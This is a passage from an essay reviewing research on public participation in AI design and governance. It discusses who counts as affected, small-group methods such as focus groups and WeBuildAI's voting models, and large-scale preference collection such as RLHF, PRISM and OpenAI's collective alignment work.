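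Participants don't always want a system to impose their views, however. In 2023, OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to influence generative AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the programme in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, drawing also on their own participation exercises. They quote a participant who, when asked about abortion, wanted the person facing the decision to get information and support from somebody who would not push them towards any option. Whether public input threatens minorities thus depends partly on what the organisers ask. Organisers who ask which moral view an assistant should hold encourage participants to outvote each other, but they can avoid this by asking how it should treat users who disagree. Moats and Ganguly themselves criticise assumptions that the ten teams shared but rarely stated, and encourage other forms of participation,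 perhaps from outside the technology industry.

One alternative is to leave moral questions to specialists. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) call this approach "epistocratic" and contrast it with democratic approaches, in which affected people decide which values an AI system should follow. Specialists may be better at predicting how a definition of fairness will work in practice. But knowing that one definition would flag fewer innocent people and another would catch more fraud doesn't settle how many false accusations a society should accept. An essay from Publix, a Berlin centre for journalism, similarly argues that good collective decisions about AI require technical expertise and also input on values from groups that try to promote the public interest.

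Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight common sceptical arguments. They call these "traps" because the arguments seem plausible at first but turn out to be misconceptions. Refuting the arguments does not show that participation works, and Zimmermann and colleagues do not claim that it settles the matter. They accept that democratizing AI may well have drawbacks, and they say that people still disagree about what it means and whether it is desirable.

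### Is participation the wrong remedy for injustice?

Himmelreich objects that democratic control may leave injustices such as biased hiring software in place. The objection applies in theory as well as in practice, since even a perfectly fair vote can produce an unjust result, particularly when the majority benefits from the injustice.

Lin points out that Himmelreich's objection applies to only one version of democratizing AI, direct and broad participation in its governance. The phrase can also refer to wider use of AI or wider involvement in developing it, and democratic governance can also work through existing institutions or deliberation among representatives. Lin does not conclude that these other versions always reduce injustice, since some have limited effects and others may strengthen unfair hierarchies. Lin therefore warns against "democracy washing", in which a vague label protects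 a practice from scrutiny.

The label "democratization" can be very misleading. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) observes that in business it usually means giving companies broad access to AI, without giving the communities it affects any control. Zimmermann (2026), in *How to Fight the Broligarchy by Democratizing AI*, also distinguishes using a technology from controlling how companies build it. If a company gave every household a free voice assistant, users would still have no say in how long the assistant waited for them to speak.

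Maas and Moreno Inglés agree with the critics that participation alone does too little. They think researchers in participatory AI have paid too little attention to law and ownership, and that participation needs "teeth". They recommend new regulation, external audits and exploring other forms of ownership for AI. They also think stakeholders need to be able to refuse a system altogether.

Himmelreich wants better democratic institutions instead of more participation, while Maas and Moreno Inglés want institutions that give participants power, so the disagreement between them is fairly narrow. Philadelphia's residents had both seats on a committee and the power to hold up the city's plans. Himmelreich's objection is therefore strongest against the kind of participation that companies can most easily offer, in which people give their views and the company decides.

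A related argument is that democratic control of large language models is infeasible. *AI Narrative Breakdown* calls it illusory because designing and producing these models takes immense technical and organisational effort, though it might be possible for small specialised systems. The paper compares large AI to nuclear power, which only powerful organisations can operate. But governments license and inspect nuclear plants, and some have held referendums on whether to keep them. A system that only a few experts can run may still be under public control, even if the public has no part in its detailed design.

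### Who counts as "everyone"?

*The Right to AI* (2025) claims that every individual and community affected by AI is entitled to shape, critique and govern it. Political philosophers would ask who counts as affected. Democratic theory calls this the boundary problem. Someone has to determine who belongs to a group before it can decide anything democratically, and the group can't vote on its membership without already having members.

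Broad participation requires deciding who should take part. For a national law, the participants are usually the country's citizens, but AI has no equivalent group. Companies can sell the same software almost anywhere, so Himmelreich argues that the society living under AI is the whole world. According to Maas and Moreno Inglés, the difficulty grows with a system's reach. A medical tool affects a fairly limited group, a system used in public administration affects every citizen, and ChatGPT has users across the globe.

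One form of the all-affected principle gives everyone affected by a decision an equal part in making it. Under the rival all-subjected principle, only people who can be forced to comply with the decision have this claim. Suppose a company sells a voice assistant worldwide, and some banks and a welfare agency use it to answer their phones. The company now has to choose how long the assistant should wait before it replies.

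| Person | A say under the all-affected principle? | A say under the all-subjected principle? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who uses the assistant to play music at home | Yes, though little is at stake | No, because they can stop using it |
| A customer who stutters, whose bank uses it | Yes | Probably not, if they can change banks |
| A claimant who must use it to keep their benefits | Yes | Yes, although the agency does the forcing |
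| A programmer at the company | Yes, if the choice affects their work | Yes, because they have to carry it out or risk their job |

The all-affected principle would give hundreds of millions of people an equal say in the decision. Someone who wants their music to start half a second sooner would have as much influence as a claimant whom the voice assistant keeps cutting off. One could instead weight people's influence by how much they stand to lose, but then someone would have to measure the losses, and participants would no longer have an equal say.

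Choosing participants is also logically difficult because who is affected depends on what the company decides. Keeping the present pause may affect nobody new, whereas shortening it could shut thousands of people out of their bank accounts. The company has to choose the participants before it knows the outcome. It could invite everyone whom any option might affect, but this would make the group even larger.

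The all-subjected principle produces a much more manageable group, but it leaves out the bank customer who stutters. Being free to leave does little for this customer if every other bank also has a voice menu. Under this principle, who gets a say also depends heavily on which organisation uses the software. The claimant gains a say because a welfare agency has made the assistant compulsory, which may happen years after the company designed it. This is a reason to involve people again when an organisation adopts a system, since the original developer may not know who will be forced to use it.

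*To democratize or not to democratize AI?* (2024) suggests the more practical approach of first deciding which part of the system is under discussion and then asking who is closest to it. When a warehouse uses AI to organise tasks, the algorithm sets the pace of work, and badly designed software can exhaust the staff. The staff should therefore help to shape the algorithm, while investors and promoters have a weaker claim. This approach works well in a warehouse, where the employer knows who the workers are, but it is less helpful for a general-purpose assistant, which can end up in thousands of different workplaces.

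### May companies exclude outsiders?

The political theorist William Chan concludes in *The boundary problem of democratising AI in the workplace* (2026) that companies may legitimately deny non-employees an equal say in research and development and on internal oversight bodies.

Besides the two principles above, Chan considers solidarity, a shared identity that helps people listen to each other, and the effects of including more people. Employees have shared interests and a common culture, and they have to obey their managers or risk losing their jobs. Outsiders may be affected by what the company does, but they lack this solidarity and are not under the company's authority. Chan also does not see why the benefits of including outsiders, such as better decisions or a better public understanding of AI, would require giving them as much power as employees, which leaves being affected as the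 only one of the four criteria that outsiders meet.

Chan argues that if democratizing AI means giving outsiders equal power, its supporters need a much stronger justification than the fact that a product affects people. Chan does not object to companies asking outsiders for advice, but argues that if democratizing AI means only this kind of input, it is uncontroversial and adds little to what companies already do when they test products on volunteers.

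But many arrangements fall between the two. Residents could have a minority of the seats on a board, or a veto over one use of their data. New Haven's residents had a majority on the board, which is far more than input, but they were not city employees. A community could have a strong claim to control its recordings but no claim to help set the company's budget.

The criterion of solidarity is also doubtful. People who stutter may share more with each other than a company's lawyers share with its engineers, and Māori speakers had a common identity when they wrote the rules for their recordings. When employees do think alike, that can be a disadvantage, because they are likely to overlook the same faults.

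As for subjection, Chan's own example of a compulsory system is a state that requires citizens to record their health in an app during a pandemic and may prosecute those who don't. These citizens have a strong claim to a say in the app, even though they don't work for its developer. Chan could answer that they should take their claim to the state, since the state is coercing them. This is partly right, but a say in the law alone will not help people much if the developer has designed the app so that they cannot use it.

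Chan's proposal for workplace democracy is more convincing than the argument for exclusion. Employees who press for ethical AI are in a weak position, and several large technology companies have dismissed staff from their AI ethics teams while calling for AI to be democratized. If managers ignore their own specialists, they have even less reason to listen to outsiders. Chan therefore favours workplace democracy, from works councils to worker ownership, combined with stronger democratic control of technology companies by the state.

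This is close to where participatory design began, and it shares a weakness with the UTOPIA project, which is that workers with power may use it for their own benefit. Chan acknowledges that employees could all support a harmful product because it makes money, and relies on the state to restrain them. The people it harms would then depend on two sets of representatives they may never have met.

### Which objections apply to the worst affected?

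All these arguments apply more strongly to involving everyone than to involving only the people a system harms most. A company that spends ten hours with each of twenty people who stutter needs 200 hours of their time, which largely answers the objection that developers can't afford participation. Himmelreich's point about injustice still applies, because the work falls on a few people who may have little time or money to spare, and paying them removes only part of the burden.

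The objection about legitimacy has little force here. An engineer doesn't need a democratic mandate to ask people who stutter for information about why a speech recogniser keeps failing. When the people worst affected are benefit claimants who have no choice about using a system, Himmelreich's own coercion condition supports giving them a say. But his test doesn't support marginalised people's claims to a share of control over an ordinary commercial product, so those claims have to rely on the argument from self-determination.

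The objection that participation is redundant is also weaker. Elections do least for small groups, and an issue as specific as the pause setting in a voice menu is unlikely to affect the result. The objection still applies where a group already has an effective legal remedy. If the law clearly requires a bank to offer an alternative to its voice menu, the bank should provide one without first holding workshops to ask whether customers want it.

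Targeted participation protects a minority from being outvoted, but that minority can overlook other people's needs. For example, people who stutter may ask for a long pause before the assistant replies, which would make it tiresome for someone with poor concentration. Developers therefore still have to test a small group's proposals with the other people they would affect.

The argument that participation is the wrong remedy applies almost as strongly when a company involves only the worst-affected people. If the company is free to ignore its participants, it can ignore these people too. They may give better advice than a random sample of the public, but they still need a law, a contract or a vote to make the company act on it.

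The boundary problem is smaller but remains. Somebody has to identify the worst affected people before they can take part, and this will often be the company, using what it already knows. It may have many complaints from people who stutter, but it will have none from speakers of a rare dialect who gave up after one failed call, so nobody there will think to invite them.

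## How do small-group methods work, and what can they find out?

In small-group methods, researchers spend hours with a handful to a few dozen people. Participants may tell stories about their lives, react to examples of what a system does, or help build part of it. The findings depend heavily on who takes part.

### Finding participants

Most projects find people through organisations, such as charities and advocacy groups. For *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 participatory AI projects and interviewed five researchers about recruitment. Researchers usually made first contact, and they mostly recruited future users of the system or people who produced and labelled its data. Some teams deliberately left people out. For instance, one team that built a tool for healthcare workers did not recruit patients, who are harder to engage and would not use the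 tool.

All five interviewees relied heavily on people they already knew. Approaching strangers worked less well. One interviewee's colleague emailed dozens of local nonprofits, but no collaboration resulted. Another interviewee said that an offer of payment from an unfamiliar organisation can look like "weird marketing research", but made cold calls anyway, because relying on existing contacts means "talking to the same people with the same interests". Recruiting through existing contacts is therefore likely to worsen the problem Táíwò describes, in which well-connected members speak for a whole group.

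The interviewees also found it hard to fund this work, particularly because partner organisations need to be paid for their time too. Some communities distrust researchers because a university treated them badly in the past. One interviewee left out a whole group because the paperwork could have added years to the project, and later thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. That is sensible if a team wants to discover problems it doesn't know about, but it is misleading to present the views of a biased sample as the group's opinion.

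Kim and colleagues had a similar limitation. They contacted ten researchers they already knew of, interviewed five, and did not interview any community organisations. Their study is therefore better at explaining why researchers struggle to find participants than why people decline to take part. Published papers seldom explain refusals, since researchers tend to write up the recruitment that worked.

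### Stories before there is a system

*AI From the Margins (AIM)* sought to learn about patients' lives before anybody proposed a system, an approach based on standpoint theory. A hospital that asks patients to comment on a planned risk calculator, by contrast, has already decided that they need one. The study involved 13 women and non-binary people of colour in the Netherlands, recruited through community centres and word of mouth. Eight met in the mornings and five in the afternoons, for three to four hours once a week over four weeks.

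In the first session, the leader asked everyone to describe healthcare experiences that had been important to them. This approach comes from biographic narrative interviewing, in which the interviewer asks one open question and people choose which events to talk about. One participant had walked out on a family doctor who responded to her child's bulging belly button with a remark about "dark children in Africa". Another had taken a crying child to a doctor, who told her she couldn't just come in like that. She went to a different doctor, and the child spent two weeks in hospital with a lung virus.

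In the second session, the groups turned these stories into rules for healthcare. They wanted doctors to listen, take patients seriously and stop prescribing painkillers instead of listening. Participants asked for copies of the rules and talked about starting a petition.

The researchers introduced AI only in the third session, when they asked whether it should have any role and, if so, where and how. Participants found this difficult. "It is hard to think about something I do not have knowledge about," one said. The session leader then described an application under development that estimates people's risk of heart disease, but participants often talked about a recent leak of cervical screening records instead. One, who did not feel that her healthcare provider understood her, asked how AI would do any better.

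Five policy workers from the municipality joined the last session, three in one group and two in the other, to help draft guidelines for AI in healthcare. Participants preferred to ask them why the healthcare system was failing its patients, recorded their answers and asked for their contact details. Some of the policy workers were frustrated that participants knew so little about AI, and neither group produced guidelines.

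The researchers think other projects could replace these particular techniques, but they insist on seven preconditions.

| Precondition | What it requires | An example from the Dutch sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Participants and researchers produce knowledge together | The leader asked what participants hoped to gain |
| Decolonising stance | Participants decide which questions matter and what counts as knowledge | Participants wrote rules from their own stories |
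| Centring marginalised standpoints | Lived experience is the foundation, rather than one input among many | Two sessions on healthcare came before any mention of AI |
| Flexible methods | Researchers follow where participants lead | The leader let the discussion move to the data leak |
| Availability of refusal | Participants can reject parts of the research, or AI itself | The third session asked whether AI should have a role at all |
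| Accessibility | The time, place and practical arrangements suit participants | The groups met in a local community centre, with food |
| Co-ownership | Participants have control over the process and its results | Participants could obtain the recordings and change later sessions |

In their stories, the participants' main complaint was that doctors did not listen to them. A consultation about a risk calculator would probably have missed this. A more accurate calculator would not solve the problem, and could add to it if it learned from notes in which doctors had left out what patients told them.

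The study can't show that the method works better than others, and the researchers describe it as a worked example rather than a test. An ordinary interview study might have produced the same complaints. The researchers also believe that the preconditions depend on each other, and that the food and the familiar building made reciprocity possible. But both groups had all seven preconditions, so the study can't show which of them mattered.

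The researchers count the absence of guidelines as a result, because the last session exposed how far apart the policy workers and the patients were. That gap was worth knowing about, but if a session counts as useful whether or not it achieves its aim, it is hard to say what would count as a failure.

### Giving people something to react to

The Dutch participants spoke confidently about healthcare but hesitantly about AI. Other recent projects have tried to make AI easier to discuss by giving people something concrete to work with.

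*Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) describes two workshops, one with eight members of the public and one with six. After a short introduction to AI, participants finished stories about AI agents (systems that can carry out tasks for people) and built models of imaginary agents from Lego, Play-Doh and scrap paper. The researchers acknowledge that an introduction by computer scientists can influence what people then imagine.

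The public made 14 models. In a third workshop, 43 people, including officials and experts from industry, judged whether the agents were feasible and when they might arrive. The people who had made the models weren't there, so they couldn't correct an expert who misunderstood a model. Schneiders and colleagues had recruited new participants each time to hear from a wider range of people, but now think it may be better to keep the same people throughout.

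Comics can also help people discuss a technology without technical knowledge. For *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026) worked with a mental health organisation in New Jersey whose staff have been through similar difficulties to the people they support. Sixteen of these "peer specialists" and ten service users took part in comicboarding, a design method that uses comic strips, to discuss a system that would use a language model to make recommendations during support sessions. Participants worried that its advice would be too generic for local circumstances, that it could damage the trust between specialist and service user, and that specialists would gradually lose their skills.

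These concerns are more specific than anything the Dutch groups said about AI. But the organisation was already interested in the system, which may have made it harder for participants to say that nobody should build it. Peng and colleagues say they did not assume that language models belong in this kind of work.

A project can also start with open interviews and bring in a prototype later. In *AMINA*, Mokhberi, Das and Ahmed (2026) interviewed 27 people involved in charitable groups run by Iranian immigrants. Many of these groups have no official status and organise through Telegram chats, so they cannot use much of the software and support meant for registered charities. If the researchers had started by showing people a donation platform, they might have collected comments on a registration form that many groups could never complete.

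The researchers made recognising informal groups one of their design goals, held a design session with participants, and built a prototype assistant. Seven people then tried it and thought it might reduce the work of reporting to donors. Seven interviews about a prototype are enough to find flaws in it, but not to establish that volunteers would keep using it.

### Turning remarks into rules for a chatbot

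Developers often steer a chatbot with a written list of rules. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) investigated how such a list would differ if it came from marginalised groups. Between December 2022 and March 2023, the Google DeepMind researchers held eight online focus groups in the United States, two each with women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. An outside company recruited the 44 participants.

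To create conversations for participants to discuss, the researchers started with common stereotypes about each group, listed by experts on online abuse. They used one chatbot to elicit subtle versions of these from another, then picked ambiguous examples, partly to avoid exposing participants to anything very offensive. In one, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot replies that after five years as a software engineer the user is "no longer considered underprivileged".

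Participants rated each conversation privately on a seven-point scale and explained their ratings. They then discussed the conversations for 90 minutes and rated them again.

Two researchers turned participants' remarks into rules. For example, when someone said an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. After merging similar rules from different sessions and asking outside experts to check that the wording matched what participants had meant, they had 38 rules.

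Bergman and colleagues then compared these with the rules that developers wrote for three chatbots: Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They sorted all the rules into ten categories, sometimes placing a rule in more than one. Six of the categories appear here, as a share of each list.

| Category | Focus groups | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
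| Honesty | 11% | 16% | 21% | 0% |
| Impartiality | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Helpfulness | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Humility | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Respect for human rights | 0% | 11% | 0% | 13% |

The focus groups put far more emphasis on impartiality than the developers did. They also wanted a chatbot that admits uncertainty and doesn't guess who it is talking to. According to *Desired behaviors*, an article on how developers choose values for AI, the developers' priorities began with researchers at Anthropic, who adopted "helpful, honest, and harmless" in 2021 partly because the words were "simple and memorable". OpenAI and DeepMind later adopted them with small changes.

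Participants mostly commented on the conversations they were shown, which the researchers had chosen as examples of subtle prejudice. People who don't see a chatbot explain how to make a weapon are unlikely to suggest a rule against it, so the percentages do not show that marginalised people care less about harm or human rights.

The study also had no comparison group of people from more privileged backgrounds. Perhaps most users want sources and balanced answers, in which case the table reflects a difference between users and developers rather than between marginalised people and everyone else. None of the three chatbots is current, so the table shows what developers prioritised in 2022 and 2023.

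The reasons participants gave are more useful than the totals. In one conversation, the chatbot attributed the small number of African Americans in technology to unequal access to computers and the internet. A participant called this "partly correct" but pointed out that states provide worse services to black schools. A developer who saw only a rating would learn that the answer was mediocre, but not what it left out.

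Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that participants didn't write the rules or have to agree on them. Some rules conflict, for instance when avoiding harm makes an answer less helpful, and the focus groups didn't decide which should take priority. The researchers also leave open whether a chatbot following these rules would do less harm than one following the developers' rules.

### Letting models vote on people's behalf

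Somebody has to interpret what a focus group says before it can affect a system. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) tried to avoid much of this step by having each participant train a small model of their own judgement, then using the models' outputs as votes.

The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Employees chose who received each donation, often based on convenience, and 20 per cent of the recipient organisations got 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to share the food more fairly. But sending more food to poor areas could mean longer drives, and the employees were unsure how to balance the two.

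The charity's employees took part, along with donors, volunteers and staff of recipient organisations who had answered an email to its contact list. There were 23 participants, counting a couple as one, and all but one person was white. The people who ate the food did not take part, because the charity had no contact details for them and Lee and colleagues thought these people knew too little about how it operated. Staff at the recipient organisations stood in for them as "proxy participants".

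Participants first chose which recipient should get a donation in each of 40 to 50 imaginary pairs. The recipients differed in eight factors, including travel time, the local poverty rate and how long ago they had last received food. Software then searched for the factor weights that best explained each person's choices.

Suppose a volunteer's fitted model gives poverty a weight of 3 and travel time a weight of −2, with each factor scored from 0 to 1. A food pantry with a poverty score of 0.8 and a travel score of 0.5 gets 3 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.4 points. A shelter with scores of 0.3 and 0.1 gets 0.7, so the model ranks the pantry higher.

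Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand. Of the 15 who completed the sessions, ten thought the trained model represented them better and five preferred their own rule. One of the five kept his rule even though it matched only 76 per cent of his answers to new questions, compared with 90 per cent for the trained model. He believed that a policy should follow from principles rather than individual cases.

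How the researchers asked the question affected the answer. One of the charity's employees favoured poor areas when she wrote her rule, but gave more weight to travel time when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. Delgado and colleagues describe a similar change in another project on sharing out resources, where a participant might start by wanting resources nearby, then begin to consider poverty and income while comparing pairs. A model of somebody's judgement can therefore go out of date before the project ends. Lee and colleagues partly dealt with this by letting participants retrain their models, and 13 participants did.

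### The Borda count

When a donation came in, every model ranked all the possible recipients, and a voting method called the Borda count combined the rankings. With four options, a voter's first choice gets three points, the second two, the third one and the last none. The option with the most points wins. Here is an invented example with three voters.

| | Driver | Donor | Shelter worker | Total |
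|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food pantry | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Shelter | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Youth club | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Church kitchen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The shelter wins, although two of the three voters put the pantry first, which would be enough to win a simple majority vote. The Borda count can therefore help a minority that strongly objects to the majority's favourite, as long as the majority finds another option nearly as good.

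It also has the weakness that the winner can depend on options that had no chance of winning. If the youth club and the church kitchen were closed that day, first place would be worth one point and last place none. The pantry would then beat the shelter two points to one, even though nobody had changed their mind.

Participants chose to weight votes unequally. On average they gave 46 per cent of the voting power to the charity's employees, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Three employees shared the 46 per cent and eight people from recipient organisations shared the 24 per cent, so each employee had about five times the voting power of each person from a recipient organisation. Participants reasoned that the employees knew the whole operation, but this weighting also gave the most power to the people whose decisions had led to the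 uneven distribution.

*WeBuildAI* reports that in a test on 1,760 past donations, the algorithm shared the food much more evenly than the employees had. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every recipient gets the same and 100 when one gets everything, fell from 68 to 42. The median poverty rate of the areas receiving donations rose from 18.3 to 21.6 per cent, and the median distance fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles.

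This is a clear improvement over the employees' choices, but participation may not be the cause. Lee and colleagues did not compare the algorithm with one that engineers had designed alone. Employees tended to choose organisations they remembered from recent donations, and any program that considers every eligible organisation would avoid that. Choosing recipients at random produced an even lower Gini coefficient of 32, though it did not favour poorer areas. The test was also a simulation, so no volunteer had to agree to the new trips.

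Employees learned from the models that some volunteers gave recipients' needs as much weight as short drives. The employees had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, and one wondered whether she had only been hearing from the volunteers who complained. Openness also reduced one volunteer's trust in the charity, because the volunteer saw how little weight the employees gave to poverty and access to food.

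### When the best option is not on the list

Preference elicitation means asking people to rate, rank or choose between options that someone else has set. Its main weakness is that people cannot ask for something that isn't on the list, as in the playground surveys that Arnstein criticised. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) studies this problem in San Francisco's schools.

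From 2011, families in the city could rank as many of its 72 elementary schools as they liked, and an algorithm assigned places to satisfy these rankings as far as possible. The school district hoped this would make classrooms more diverse, but segregation got worse, and in 2018 the district voted to redesign the system.

Robertson and Salehi interviewed parents and found that the rankings left out a great deal. Researching schools took time that many families didn't have. White, well-off parents said their peers favoured the same few schools. Parents without a car could not choose a distant school because there were too few bus routes. An advisory council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods rather than places across town, but they could not express this by ranking existing schools.

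The algorithm could not distinguish a family that loved its local school from one that had no way of reaching a better one. If both ranked the local school first and got it, both counted as satisfied. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained segregated.

Robertson and Salehi still think rankings can be useful when participants have roughly equal power and resources. For schools, they suggest letting families weigh factors such as distance or language programmes, after a public discussion about which factors to include.

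Lee and colleagues had similarly taken their factors from earlier interviews, but they kept only those that people mentioned most often and that had reliable data. A concern that only one person raised, or that nobody had measured, could not influence the algorithm. Adding a "none of these" option to each question, with space to explain, would be an easy way to notice such concerns.

### What a dozen people can tell a developer

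One person is enough to reveal a problem developers did not know about. If a fault affects one in ten members of a community, a random group of 13 has about a 75 per cent chance of including at least one person affected, and a group of 44 has a 99 per cent chance. For a fault that affects one in a hundred, the chances drop to 12 and 36 per cent, which is another reason to recruit people who have already run into faults.

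Researchers can learn very little from a small group about how common a problem is. If four out of 13 people report a fault, the true share in their community could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 58 per cent, even if the 13 were a random sample. The groups described here were not random samples, and people who come to a community centre or answer a charity's email may differ from their neighbours in ways that affect their answers.

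Discussion makes counting even less reliable, because people influence one another. When one of the Dutch participants described her doctor's remark, others shook their heads and said they'd had similar experiences. Her story may have reminded them of real events, or they may partly have been showing sympathy. Bergman and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting private ratings before each discussion, which recorded people's first opinions.

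Small groups are much better than surveys at revealing people's reasons. A survey might show that many people who stutter dislike a voice assistant. In a small group, one person might explain that it interrupts them, and another that it mishears repeated sounds and answers the wrong question. These problems need different fixes, and a developer can test each one.

A team that also needs numbers can use what it hears from a small group to write better questions for a larger sample. Six volunteers' models were enough to show 412 Food Rescue that not every driver puts a short trip first, but the charity would still have to ask the rest of its drivers before planning longer routes.

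## How do large-scale methods work, and do they hear small groups?

Large-scale public input reaches language models in three main ways. People can rate a model's answers, and developers then train the model to produce answers that score well. People can vote on written rules for the model's behaviour. A randomly selected panel of citizens can also discuss a question and recommend what developers or governments should do.

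Surveys and votes can involve thousands of people, but a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population can be overlooked at almost any step, from recruitment to the final count.

### Rating answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

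Many developers fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If answer A has the score *a* and answer B has the score *b*, the probability that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer a short answer to a long one. The short answer then scores about 0.85 higher, because ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, and training pushes the chatbot towards short answers for everybody rather than a 70/30 mix. The 30 per cent who prefer long answers get short ones too, unless the developer has recorded who they are and adapts the chatbot to them.

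*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) classifies RLHF as consultation. The raters are usually crowdworkers or contractors, the developer decides what counts as a good answer, and most documentation reveals little about who the raters are.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of language model replies and detailed information about the raters. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants chose their own topics, although the researchers asked that some conversations be about personal values and others about controversies. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and participants rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

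The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Mistral 7B, a small model, ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated a few people choosing a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew samples of US participants, let each sample pick its favourite model, and measured how well that model suited the others. Smaller samples were more likely to pick a model that suited people badly. Samples of 100 men also picked worse models for the whole population than representative samples of the same size did. Samples of 100 white people tended to pick models that suited the population better on average than those picked by representative samples, but suited non-white people worse. A developer that looked only at the average would think that excluding non-white people had helped.

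No choice of raters would have produced a model that suited most people. When US participants saw the most popular model beside three others, they picked it only 45 per cent of the time.

PRISM's participants do not represent the world's population either. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLURAL* that over 65 per cent are white and over 40 per cent come from the United States or the United Kingdom. All the participants spoke English.

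### When the options are too similar

Like San Francisco's school rankings, ratings only let people judge the options they are given, which may not include what they want. In the case of ratings, a language model usually writes those options. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare this to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit.

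Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model always produces secular replies, raters can only choose between those, and the developer won't learn from their ratings that anyone wanted a religious one.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose between four replies, three of which the researchers had selected to express contrasting values. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models write their own answers to the same requests. In English, almost all the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression rather than tradition and security, and their answers matched only 41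 per cent of people's preferences.

Generating more replies from the same model did little to help. On average, only 15 per cent of sets of four replies included at least one that expressed traditional values. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four replies at once that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60 per cent. This instruction also made it much easier to train models on preferences that the original replies had hidden.

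Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and people explained their choice in 44 per cent of them. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people compared the same answers, so researchers can see how much they disagree.

This improves on PRISM for differences in religion or politics, but it is less likely to help people whose needs are not about values. For example, a model asked to write four replies with diverse values may format all of them as tables, which would leave a blind participant whose screen reader handles tables badly with no good option.

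*Rushes* (Xu, Leandro and colleagues, 2026) instead records what people do. Its dataset contains 44,226 choices that 8,167 players made in six interactive story games. Players could pick a listed continuation of the story or suggest their own, which partly solves the problem of missing options. But a choice in a game shows what holds someone's attention, which may differ from what they think a chatbot should do.

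### Turning rankings into rules

Ratings can also help a company revise its written rules. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of up to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. They explained their rankings and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave.

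People agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Because the 80 per cent is an average, it is a poor measure of how often small groups agreed. If 2 per cent of participants had never agreed with the model and everyone else had agreed 82 per cent of the time, the average would still have been about 80 per cent.

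OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a model searched the rankings for patterns and tested possible changes to the rules. In the other, a researcher read people's reasons and wrote proposals by hand. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the chatbot to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this. Reading every explanation becomes impractical as the number of participants grows, so larger exercises are more likely to miss this kind of detail.

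OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against the company's safety policy and product plans. They adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not check with participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it left disagreements among participants for later research.

The follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), gives more information about those disagreements. It contains about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, most with participants' ratings of how much each one mattered. The full version keeps criteria that conflict, while a shorter version keeps up to four per prompt, chosen for their high ratings and compatibility. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

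One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion is that the chatbot should avoid moral or religious commentary, while another is that it should include the Islamic context that explains why people there accept the practice. The shorter version leaves out the Islamic context and requires a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and some simple analogies.

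Even the full version depends on who happened to see each prompt. About 17 people judged each prompt, so there was only about a 29 per cent chance of including anyone from a 2 per cent group. If such a person wrote their own criterion, no other participant saw it or could support it.

Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on 982 people, most of whom had taken part before. Scores based on the criteria were right about 75 per cent of the time when predicting which of two answers the crowd preferred on average, but only slightly more than 60 per cent of the time when predicting an individual's choice, partly because individuals disagree.

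### Voting on the rules

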